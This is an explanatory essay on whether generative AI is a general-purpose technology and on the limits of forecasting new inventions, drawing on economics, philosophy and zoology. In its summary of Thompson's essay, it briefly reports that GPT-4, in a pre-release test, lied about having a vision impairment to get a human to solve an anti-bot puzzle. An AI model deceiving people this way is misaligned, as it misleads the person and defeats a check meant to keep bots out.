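# Why the future of a new general-purpose technology is hard to predict

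## What a general-purpose technology is, and why a new one has been called larval

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time and prompts many further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Each began much smaller than it became, and early observers mostly misjudged what it would turn into. Economists now ask whether generative AI, software that produces text, images or program code on request, is a general-purpose technology too. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that it is. If they are right, the history of the older technologies gives some indication of how well anyone can predict the future of this one.

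### The three marks

The common definition of a general-purpose technology goes back to a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, summarise its three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving, which keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Much of this invention happens in the industries that use the technology, which is why Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, calls it "complementary innovation".

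The marks of a general-purpose technology matter to growth because they work together. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while firms are adopting it, and the boost fades once everyone who wants the invention has it. With a general-purpose technology, as Baily and colleagues describe it, each improvement in the core technology makes new applications worth inventing, and adoption starts again.

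Steam drove mine pumps, then factory machinery, then railways and ships. Electricity reached every branch of American manufacturing within a few decades of the 1890s. It also reached homes, and household appliances followed. Computers spread through offices and homes, made the internet possible, and help engineers design the chips for the next computers. A general-purpose technology need not be a machine. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

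Most technologies have all three marks to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau concede, so the class has no sharp boundary. In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field illustrated the problem with the cotton gin, which had large effects although it served a single purpose, and the felt-tipped pen, which has general uses but changed little. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer with a longer list of marks, including a lack of close substitutes, which rules out the pen. They agree that a narrower invention such as the gin can have large effects. They also leave productivity out of the definition, because they regard a jump in productivity as a possible effect of a general-purpose technology.

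Their list contains one more mark that the 1995 definition leaves implicit: these technologies start out crude and incomplete, often with a narrow range of uses. The electronic computer, in their judgement, clearly did not belong to the class in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, and they can point to no year in which it crossed over. (Whether anyone can spot such a technology before the crossing is a harder question.)

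### Diffusion, complements, productivity and language models

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people and firms that could use it. It is hard to measure. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms were using AI in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues trace much of the gap to differences in which firms answered. The Census Bureau's sample of 200,000 firms contains only a handful of large corporations, while McKinsey's is heavily weighted towards them. The figures also differ when workers are counted instead of firms. Half of the workers Gallup surveyed at the end of 2025 had used AI at work, and 13 per cent used it daily.

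A complement is an invention, skill, building or way of organising work without which a technology is of little use. An electric lamp needs a generator and a wire to the house, and rural America waited a long time for the wire. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the main barrier to using home computers was probably learning how, in which case the missing complement was a skill.

Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution to growth. A machine's score on a test measures neither. A developer who raises that score by spending more on computing has improved the machine, but productivity rises only if people can accomplish more for the same cost.

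A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, generates text by predicting what should come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, during which the program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that writing. When a user types a request, the model splits the text into pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It then computes how relevant each token is to every other, a step called attention, and refines the result through many layers of calculation. Developers usually train the model again on instructions and human preferences so that it answers a question instead of just continuing it.

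### Five targets of a forecast

Someone who asks what a new technology "will become" may want any of five different answers. Thomas Edison's incandescent lamp, which he was testing in New Jersey in 1879, illustrates them.

| Target | A question about electric light in 1879 |
|---|---|
| Later performance | How much light will a dollar buy in thirty years? |
| Later form | Will each building have its own generator, or will one station feed a whole region? |
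| Uses | What besides lamps will run on the current? |
| Speed of spread | When will most homes have it? |
| Effects on society | What will happen to wages, factory output and housework? |

Performance here means capability, or what the technology can do when tested, together with the cost of doing it. An effect is a change in output, work, wages or daily life caused by people using the technology. A forecaster can be right about one of the five and badly wrong about another, as happened with electricity and computing.

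A technology can improve faster than an earlier one without spreading faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, yet businesses were slower to adopt it. Electrification stopped accelerating about 1905, some eleven years after the Niagara Falls power station opened. The adoption of information technology kept accelerating until about 1997, twenty-six years after Intel produced the chip from which they date the computer era. Households adopted the personal computer about as fast as they had adopted electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau admit that they do not know why information technology didn't spread faster. One of their guesses is that buyers do well to wait when prices are falling so steeply. If so, a forecaster who foresaw the fall in prices in 1971 would have had good reason to expect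 computers to spread faster than electricity, when falling prices would in fact slow their adoption.

A technology's economic effects can also lag behind its spread. Growth in American output per hour fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and began to pick up only after 1915. Something similar may be happening with AI. In *Nobody Knows Anything*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the current chatbots the fastest-growing technology class in modern history, but reported that economists had struggled to find solid signs of them in official employment data. The best-known exception was a Stanford paper that found a 13 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, but other economists disputed its methods.

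Form is harder to illustrate with numbers, but the chatbot is a fair example. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to as many as 175 billion in 2020, and researchers had already found that larger models trained on more text performed better. Someone could have used that trend to make a reasonable prediction about later performance, but not to predict the chat window, which OpenAI released in late 2022. According to Baily and colleagues, the chat window made the models far more accessible than they had previously been through programming tools and specialist web pages.

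### Thompson's larva

Thompson had used an image to describe the general difficulty three years earlier. His essay *Why All the ChatGPT Predictions Are Bogus*, which *The Atlantic* published in March 2023, opens with the task he had set himself of finding a description of generative AI that would help him predict its future.

He begins with two older inventions. Someone who saw a steam engine in 1780 might have called it a device for pumping water out of coal mines. He thinks that description, though true, would have been far too narrow, because the engine was also "a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth". Someone who saw Edison's bulb in 1879 might have called it a replacement for whale oil in lamps and missed that electricity could deliver power on demand for heat and for machines no one had yet imagined.

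Then he tries to describe generative AI in the same broad way but ends up with several descriptions. Sometimes it looks to him like a minor genius: GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time, scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the 10th. Sometimes it looks like a machine for producing any content on request, such as a rhyming children's book in minutes. And sometimes it looks like the nuisance of the century. In a test before its release, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, after claiming to have a vision impairment.

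Faced with this mixture, Thompson gives up on predicting what generative AI will become and compares it to an embryo. "This thing is larval," he writes. "And it might become anything." Someone shown a picture of a tadpole-like embryo at ten days might know that it is growing exponentially, but not whether it is a frog, a dog, a woolly mammoth, a human being or something nobody has ever classified.

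Laid out as an argument, the essay runs roughly as follows:

1. An accurate account of what a new technology does now is too narrow to show what it will become.
2. A forecaster would need a broader account, of what the technology fundamentally is.
3. Generative AI in 2023 fits several broad accounts, and nothing yet observable picks out the right one.
4. So nobody can predict what generative AI will become.

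The broader account, which calls the steam engine a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth, describes one of the engine's effects. Someone could have written it only after that effect had occurred, or by forecasting it. Thompson believes this description would have allowed an 18th-century writer to predict the future, but writing it would already have required that prediction. This flaw strengthens his conclusion, because if the broad account is available only in hindsight, a forecaster has only the narrow one to use, however many descriptions seem to fit.

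He doesn't quite keep to this conclusion himself. He ends the essay by comparing AI with fire and predicting that it will both expand our minds and burn us. These predictions about effects are so vague that hardly any outcome could refute them. The embryo is also predictable in one respect, since the observer knows it is growing. So the essay is best read as a claim that form, uses and effects are hard to predict. It gives no reason to think that performance is equally hard to predict.

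Other writers have used "larval" differently. A commentary on Portside, citing the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example, describes a school of thought that sees language models as a larval form of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any task a human remote worker can. On that view, we already know what the mature technology will be, but not when it will arrive. *In its larval state*, a post on Seth's Blog, raises the opposite possibility, that AI will never mature into anything great. It says the "real question" is whether AI is more like the web and email or like virtual reality headsets.

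### Embryos, larvae and bees

In the comparison with an embryo, genes have already fixed the species it will grow into, so the observer only has to identify it. Even that can be hard. The 19th-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had two small embryos preserved in spirit that he could not identify because he had neglected to label them. They might have been lizards, small birds or very young mammals. "At present I am quite unable to say to what class they belong," he wrote, in a passage that Darwin quoted in *On the Origin of Species* and that Darwin Online reproduces.

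Von Baer concluded that embryos are most alike at the start and diverge later. Biologists have since proposed an hourglass pattern, described in *Galloanseran cranial development highlights exceptions to von Baer's laws*, in which embryos vary more at first, converge in mid-development and then diverge again. On that model, an embryo's early form can be more informative than its form in mid-development.

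Zoologists took 184 years to find out what one real larva grows into. In 1828 a naturalist described a horned, heavily armoured creature from the gut of a dolphin, called it "monstrous and misshapen", and placed it in a new genus of primitive crustaceans. Zoologists often identify larvae by catching them alive and rearing them to adulthood, but this one was too rare, and deep-sea larvae seldom survive the attempt. Bracken-Grissom, Felder and colleagues (2012), in *Phylogenetics links monster larva to deep-sea shrimp*, compared five of its genes with those of known species and found a 99.96 per cent match with a shrimp that lives thousands of metres down. The shrimp in their photograph has a carapace more than ten times as long as the larva's.

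By the late 19th century some zoologists already suspected a link with the right large group of shrimps, and by the early 20th they had the right family. Another group of crustaceans, the y-larvae, had been in the scientific literature for over a century without a known adult when *A synthesis of the external morphology of cypridiform larvae of Facetotecta* reviewed them, but their anatomy suggested that the adults live as parasites inside other animals. So "it might become anything" is an overstatement even for embryos, because an observer who cannot name the species can often name the family, or at least rule out most of the animal kingdom.

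A zoologist can identify a larva only because somebody has reared one like it, or because the adult's DNA is in a database. Someone studying technology has only a few completed cases for comparison, and each developed only once. Bekar and colleagues note that some scholars count only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, although Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that every period had a handful.

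People also disagree about which of those cases AI resembles, as Thompson (2026) describes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet, so they expect a familiar pattern of bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and new ones, and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. Their opponents expect AI systems to build better AI systems, in a cycle with no precedent. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If the opponents are right, older technologies are a poor guide to AI.

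The adult form may also not be settled yet, a problem that no collection of specimens would solve. Honeybees are an example, though not the one Thompson chose. A female honeybee larva can become either a queen or a worker, and *Detection and pH-Thermal Characterization of Proteinases Exclusive of Honeybee Worker-Fate Larvae* attributes the outcome to diet. Queens are fertile and live long, while workers are functionally sterile and die young. The two have identical genomes, and their differences depend largely on what the larva eats in its first 96 hours, according to *Genome-Wide Chromatin Structure Changes During Caste Differentiation in Honeybees*. A zoologist with the complete DNA sequence of a newly hatched larva could identify it as a honeybee, but could not tell whether it would become a queen without knowing how the hive was going to feed it.

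Technologies look at least partly like this. According to Bekar and colleagues, whether a new technology grows into a general-purpose one depends partly on its internal nature and how efficiently it comes to do its job, but also on how it interacts with other technologies, some of which may not exist yet. What firms build around an invention, what governments permit and what users adopt affect it as feeding affects a larva.

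The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a technology's eventual form is fixed and the observer has seen too few examples, better records of past technologies and closer study of the new one should help. If the form depends on decisions people haven't made yet, a forecaster must predict those decisions or wait for them, and the people making them can change the outcome. Forecasters of technology also lack a beekeeper's knowledge of the possible outcomes. The beekeeper knows that the larva will become a queen or a worker, but nobody in 1879 had a list of what electricity might become.

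## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance: can a future invention be given a probability?

An experienced beekeeper knows the possible outcomes for a larva and, from having seen how often larvae become queens, the odds of each. People forecasting the future of electricity in 1879 knew neither the possible outcomes nor their odds. How useful a probability for a future invention is depends partly on whether the forecaster lacks only the odds or also the list of outcomes.

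### Three ways of not knowing

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people do not know which outcome will occur, but they know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. They may calculate these frequencies, as with dice, or take them from records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot tell whose house will burn, but with enough policies it can predict its total losses and charge for them. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the frequencies, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

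In 1879 it was uncertain, in Knight's sense, whether each building would have its own generator or one station would feed a whole region. People could state both answers, but they had no earlier electrifications from which to estimate the odds. It was harder to predict what besides lamps would run on the current, because nobody could list all the possible outcomes. This third condition is ignorance. Knight allowed for something like it in the last of his factors in uncertainty, "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

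In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg suggested that "ignorance" is a better term than "uncertainty" for the eventual uses of the laser or the computer. By ignorance he meant that decision-makers lack "an even marginally informative probability distribution" over the outcomes. Read literally, this definition describes missing odds, a severe case of Knight's uncertainty. Some of his examples go further, because the outcome itself had not been considered. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected people to use it for private messages between two points and did not think of broadcasting, so he had not given it even a low probability.

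Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light waves had never been important to communications. They had considered the use that later transformed their industry and dismissed it, giving a probability close to zero to an outcome they could name. Marconi's mistake was to omit an outcome altogether. The two mistakes can be equally damaging, but the lawyers could have corrected theirs by examining more closely a use they already had in mind.

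People can overlook a technology's effects as easily as its uses. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. The choice of water over coal now looks right partly because of the climate, which nobody considered in making the decision. Steele and Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for being unaware of relevant possibilities. The term also covers possibilities that someone knows of but fails to think of at the time, since these affect the decision no more than unknown ones do.

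Rosenberg added that an invention's impact depends on several unknowns at once, such as how far it will improve and what other inventions will accompany it. Even a forecaster who had odds for each unknown would need to know how they depend on one another. Rosenberg doubted that anyone could identify an optimal investment without knowing this.

Anyone can still give a future invention a probability. Knight observed that a person facing a unique decision still forms an estimate of the type "a successes in b trials", and feels the same way about it as about any other probability. He thought that for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. The dispute is over what could justify one number rather than another, especially when nobody has yet thought of the invention or its use.

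### Reserving probability for "something else"

Bayesians represent a person's beliefs as probabilities that add up to one, and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Their simple reply to Rosenberg is that a forecaster who can't list every outcome can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all, a term from Abner Shimony's 1970 work. It makes the list complete by definition.

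Critics answer that the forecaster has no basis for the number. The philosopher Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects their objections, including Wesley Salmon's 1990 complaint about the "utter intractability" of the probability of the catch-all. In the usual example, physicists at the end of the 19th century could compare two classical theories by checking how well each fitted the evidence, but they could not do this for a theory that nobody had written down.

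De Canson, who defends the catch-all, replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought of only two things it could be, a novel or poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably something else. Physicists could have reasoned similarly. In 1905 Henri Poincaré described the history of abandoned theories as "the wreckage of one theory piled on the rubble of another". A physicist impressed by that history might reasonably have put a high probability on a theory not yet formulated.

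She also denies that the catch-all is a special case. The recipient cannot list every novel either, and if the giver has never mentioned novels or poetry, the odds between those two may be harder to judge than the odds of something else. Evidence can bear more or less clearly on any hypothesis, and many precisely worded ones are difficult to assess. This is a good reply to the charge that nobody can ever justify a number for the catch-all, but each number still requires evidence like the giver's tastes or Poincaré's record.

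Steele and Stefánsson have a different worry about "something else". It means everything not on the list, and a person would seemingly need access to possibilities that, by assumption, they cannot conceive of in order to grasp it. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, in which the entry stands for whatever the person suspects they have left out. This version seems to be enough for forecasting technology. If someone predicts that "the main use will be one that I haven't listed", anyone can check thirty years later by comparing the main use with the list.

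### An invented forecaster in 1900

In an invented example, a forecaster in 1900 asks who the main users of wireless will be in 1930. She gives ships 60 per cent, navies and newspapers 30 per cent, and the catch-all "something else" 10 per cent. (According to Rosenberg, Marconi had roughly the named customers in mind.) Then somebody suggests broadcasting to the public.

Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities. If the forecaster learned that navies and newspapers would never use wireless, she would strike out their 30 per cent and scale up the rest in proportion, which would leave ships with about 86 per cent and something else with about 14. The suggestion of broadcasting has the opposite effect, since it adds an entry. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. When a person becomes aware of a new outcome, the old outcomes give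 up probability to it in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If P is the forecaster's probability before she hears of broadcasting and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then

P⁺(ships) / P⁺(navies and newspapers) = P(ships) / P(navies and newspapers) = 60/30 = 2.

In Karni and Vierø's first model, people treat their current list of possible outcomes as complete, however often it has turned out not to be. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above", whose probability can fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. Finding a new region of the Earth can lower that probability because fewer regions are left to find. A discovery like the structure of DNA can raise it, because it opened up so many new questions that it increased the sense of how much remained unknown.

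Suppose the forecaster now assigns probability b to broadcasting and e to something else. Ships then get two-thirds of the remaining probability, or ⅔ × (1 − b − e), and navies and newspapers get the other third. All the revised forecasts below follow this rule.

| The forecaster's view | Ships | Navies and newspapers | Broadcasting | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she hears of broadcasting | 60% | 30% | not listed | 10% |
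| Fewer surprises remain | 60% | 30% | 4% | 6% |
| The chance of a surprise is unchanged | 54% | 27% | 9% | 10% |
| More surprises remain than she thought | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Broadcasting will probably win | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The rule allows broadcasting a probability of either 4 or 60 per cent. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not determine the probability of a newly discovered event, but they deny that this is a serious limitation, because standard Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the theory can keep a forecaster's beliefs consistent without helping her decide how probable the new event is, which is what she most wants to know.

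Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratio need not stay fixed, because a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. Before Einstein, physicists had already considered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer moves. Becoming aware of his special theory of relativity, and then accepting it, changed their relative confidence in the two answers. Similarly, the idea of broadcasting might make the forecaster notice that anyone with a receiver can listen in, which helps a ship in distress but harms a navy that needs secrecy. She might then sensibly raise the ratio from 2:1 to 3:1. A defender of the rule could reply that she has also learned a fact about wireless, so her awareness is not all that has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider a defence of this kind for their own examples and find it ad hoc, though they allow that the rule may hold in the restricted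 settings for which its supporters designed it.

The entry for "something else" can still affect what people do. Karni and Vierø imagine a patient choosing between an old medicine and a new one that did better in trials. The patient might bet that the new one is more likely to work, yet take the old one for fear that the new one has side effects nobody has thought of. Their model represents such choices by giving the unknown a value as well as a probability. The value is higher for people who are excited by the unknown than for those who fear it.

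An investor in wireless would have needed that value too. She could have counted ships and guessed how many owners would buy a set, but she could not have estimated the revenue from a use she hadn't imagined. If that use might have been worth more than all the others together, her decision could have depended mostly on the 10 per cent she knew least about.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

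The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical obstacle to predicting new knowledge at all. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* was historicism, by which he meant theories, Marxism among them, that claim to predict the course of history by discovering its laws. In a preface of 1957 he said that he had at last refuted such theories "for strictly logical reasons", as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

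1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

A Mises Wire discussion of Popper's argument calls the second premise the key step. Popper's main reason for that premise was that anyone who could work out today what science will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery, not predicted it.

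Alasdair MacIntyre turned this idea into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The prophet describes a rim, spokes and a hub for the first time, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

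### Testing the premises

The premise that knowledge shapes history is widely accepted and has many examples in the history of technology, but the conclusion is too broad, because some of the future depends on knowledge that people already have. Once power stations and copper wire existed, a forecaster could predict, without foreseeing any discovery, that more homes would get electricity. Popper accepted this. In the same preface he wrote that his argument ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence the events, and he left room for economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions.

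The premise about future knowledge is harder to defend, partly because the wheel is an unusually favourable example. Anyone who understands a description of a wheel knows most of what is needed to make one. With many inventions, the working device comes long after the idea. Rosenberg points out that Einstein had worked out the physics behind the laser by 1916, some 45 years before anyone developed the technology. During those years a physicist could have described and predicted a device that used this physics to amplify light, without having built one.

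Scientists can even describe a discovery in advance. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were measuring noise in a receiving system at Bell Labs when they found faint radiation arriving equally from all directions. According to OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, cosmologists working on the big bang theory had already predicted its character, although Penzias and Wilson did not know this. MacIntyre could reasonably reply that the cosmologists already had the concept, but this narrows his argument to the moment when somebody first thinks of a thing. Much of what forecasters want to know happens later.

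One way to make a prediction before an invention exists is to predict that people will solve a problem, without saying how. Telephone engineers knew that the vacuum tubes that amplified their signals were unreliable and ran hot, and Bell Labs looked for a substitute. A well-informed observer could have expected one without knowing that it would be the transistor, a device made from a crystal. The essay on OpenMind argues that this is common in high-technology industries, where the limits of existing machines show "in reasonably unambiguous ways" which research needs doing. For instance, the surfaces of faster jet aircraft grew so hot that engineers had to study how heat affects airflow.

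Knowing the problem does not guarantee a solution. Alchemists spent centuries on a clearly stated problem with a large reward attached, and never solved it. Nor can anyone tell from the problem what researchers will find on the way. When Bell Labs asked Karl Jansky to deal with static on overseas radiotelephone calls, he traced some of it to thunderstorms and in 1932 reported a steady hiss of unknown origin. The hiss was coming from the stars. Bell Labs could have predicted that Jansky would learn more about static, but hardly that his report would begin the science of radio astronomy.

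Forecasters can also predict a performance figure without knowing what will cause it. For example, they can extend a trend in the price of light or computing without asking which improvement will lower the price next. Such trends can break, but extending one doesn't require the forecaster to invent anything.

The remaining way is to describe what an invention would do without saying how it would work. Karni and Vierø note that people had long known about generating electricity and causing explosions before Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor made it feasible to do both with nuclear energy. The artificial general intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner and others expect is also defined by its function. Someone can define a system that does any task a remote worker can, and estimate when it will arrive, without knowing how to build it. MacIntyre's prophet could likewise have predicted that somebody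 would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and his companion would have understood him without either of them inventing the wheel.

However, this prophet would have missed waterwheels and gears. A functional forecast starts from something people already want, so it works best when the new technology replaces an old one. The transistor, for example, began as a better vacuum tube. But according to Rosenberg, neither electricity nor the laser was an obvious substitute for anything that already existed, so a forecaster who started from existing wants would have missed most of their uses. Even a correct forecast of the transistor would not have shown what people would do with the computers it made possible.

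Popper and MacIntyre's argument therefore supports less than they claimed. It limits forecasts of content, meaning what people will discover, how an unconceived device will work and which unimagined uses it will have. It has much less force against forecasts of rate, such as how fast a measured capability will improve or how soon people will solve a problem they can already state. It limits forecasts of some effects more than others. Rosenberg repeats a story that a sceptical member of Parliament asked Michael Faraday what his new discovery, electromagnetic induction, was good for. Faraday supposedly answered that he did not know, but that "someday you will tax it". The story may not be true, but the forecast was sound, and it required no knowledge of motors or power stations.

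### How much to reserve

Giving a probability to "something else" is also closer to forecasting how often unforeseen uses appear than to forecasting what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, but never which ones. Knight thought that even truly uncertain cases tend to show some regularity when people group them. The forecaster of 1900 might therefore have counted how often an earlier invention's main eventual use was missing from the first lists of its uses.

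Rosenberg's cases suggest that her 10 per cent was too low. The telephone, the radio, the computer, the transistor and the laser all acquired important uses or markets that well-placed people had not foreseen. But he chose only technologies that went on to have large economic consequences, and he says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. In 1900 the forecaster did not know whether wireless would succeed, and an invention that fails may never acquire a main use, listed or unlisted.

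A fair count would include all the inventions that once looked as promising as wireless did, even the forgotten ones, and compare what people first expected of each with what happened. Rosenberg did not attempt this. His anecdotes give a forecaster good reason to assign more than a token probability to uses nobody has thought of, but she cannot determine from them whether the right figure is 20 per cent or 70. Anyone forecasting the uses of generative AI has to choose a figure in the same way, and must first decide whether generative AI is comparable to the laser and the computer at all.

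## Can a general-purpose technology be recognised while it is new?

The three marks of a general-purpose technology (wide use, improvement over a long period and many follow-on inventions) mostly become clear only after it has been in use for some time. Someone who argues that AI will transform the economy because it is the next electricity has already assumed that it will spread and prompt inventions, which is most of what they set out to prove.

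Researchers have also applied the label freely. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, list some of the technologies that others have proposed, including carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA. Some of these may still qualify, but Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, point out that a classification based on hindsight comes too late for a manager who has to choose a strategy now. Economists have therefore looked for earlier signs in patents and job advertisements.

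### Patent citations

A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, reasoned that inventors in many different fields would cite a patent on a general-purpose technology. They started with about three million US patents from 1967 to 1999, kept the 780 most cited, and gave each a generality score:

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of the patent's citations that come from field j. If every citation comes from one field, G is 0. If four fields supply a quarter each, G is 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75.

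A patent with few citations cannot have reached many fields, so this formula scores young patents too low. Hall and Trajtenberg corrected for this by multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. The correction is right on average but unreliable when N is small, as they acknowledge. After the correction, a patent with two citations scores either 0 if both come from the same field or 1 if they don't. Someone judging a new technology would mostly be looking at patents with few citations.

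Selecting patents by generality alone found mainly chemical ones, partly because the US patent office divides chemistry into many neighbouring classes and the formula for generality treats them as far apart. So Hall and Trajtenberg looked for patents in the top fifth on three measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their field over the next five years. Of the twenty that qualified, eighteen were in information and communication technology, many of them for internet commerce or ways of writing software. The other two covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment. Hall and Trajtenberg called the exercise "a qualified success".

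A 2004 study of patent citations confirmed what most people already believed about the general-purpose technologies of the 1980s and 1990s. Its method was judged partly by whether it found them in computing and medicine, as expected. The method would have been much less useful in 1985. For example, one Siemens patent on computer architecture, filed in 1976, had almost no citations until after it expired in 1994, and then collected more than 200.

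### Testing the method on electricity

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, so a good test should identify it. In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) sorted American company patents from the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other, then traced citations to them in patents from 1976 to 2002. According to the summary in Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, the electrical patents were broader and more original than the others when they were new, but later inventors cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and for a shorter time. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology and that chemicals fitted the criteria at least as well.

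Kander and colleagues blame the method of counting citations, because inventors stop citing an idea once it is general enough to become common knowledge. A lamp designer today, for example, would not cite the electrical patents of the 1880s. This is a convincing defence of electricity as a general-purpose technology, especially since Moser and Nicholas counted citations from about fifty years after the patents. It is a weaker objection to judging a young technology by its citations, because the technology's ideas have not had time to become common knowledge.

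Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, searched the text of old patents for electrical words instead of using citations, and counted how many non-electrical classes used them. Fewer than 5 per cent of these classes did in 1850, and more than 80 per cent did by the end of the 1930s. Electrical inventions grew from about 1 per cent of all patents to nearly 10 per cent by 1930. Petralia also counted how many outside fields appeared on the same patents as electrical inventions. By that measure, electricity went from a very narrow technology to the most widely combined one by about 1920.

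On this evidence electricity met all three criteria by the early 1920s, some forty years after Edison's lamp. In principle somebody could have done the counting at the time, but Petralia also cites an estimate that electricity supplied more than half the power driving American factory machinery by 1920. An observer could by then have seen how general it was by visiting factories. The only early sign in his data was that electrical patents multiplied faster than any other category throughout the second half of the 19th century. Fast growth from a tiny base is common among new technologies, including those that never become general.

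Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether electricity raised productivity broadly. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electrical power. Kander and colleagues found that electricity raised output per unit of energy in Swedish machinery and chemicals, but they needed data from 1936 to 1987 to show it.

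### Job advertisements

Employers often advertise for a skill long before anyone can count the resulting patents. If firms in many industries want people with the same new skill, the technology is probably spreading, and if the openings are for research jobs, follow-on inventions may be on the way. Goldfarb and colleagues used online job postings to compare emerging technologies, and checked their approach against the patent methods. They found that machine learning and related data-science techniques formed a cluster that was "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology.

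Job-advertisement data are more useful to a forecaster than citation counts because they arrive within months. But comparing candidate technologies can show only which is the most promising, and even that one may not become a general-purpose technology. Advertisements also reflect what employers expect, and during a bubble employers in many industries may hire for a technology that later disappoints them.

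### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with three older inventions that affected growth differently. The light bulb is their example of an ordinary invention. Once everyone has it, output per hour is higher but grows no faster than before. The dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, is their example of a general-purpose technology. The microscope made research more productive. Economists call such a tool an invention of a method of invention, and Baily and colleagues argue that it raises growth for as long as research keeps benefiting from it.

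Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that output per hour starts at 100 and would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without any of these inventions. The light bulb adds 5 per cent once, during the first decade. The dynamo adds 5 per cent in each of the first four decades and nothing after that. The microscope permanently raises annual growth to 2 per cent.

| Output per hour after | No invention | Light bulb | Dynamo | Microscope |
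|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 116 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| 20 years | 135 | 141 | 148 | 149 |
| 40 years | 181 | 190 | 220 | 221 |
| 60 years | 244 | 257 | 297 | 328 |

After ten years, nobody could tell from output alone which kind of invention each one was, and the dynamo and the microscope have almost equal output for forty years. I chose numbers that start out equal, but real statistics are noisy enough to make inventions hard to tell apart even without that choice.

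Some growth theorists would also dispute the last column, because if new ideas become harder to find, better research tools boost growth for a long time but not permanently.

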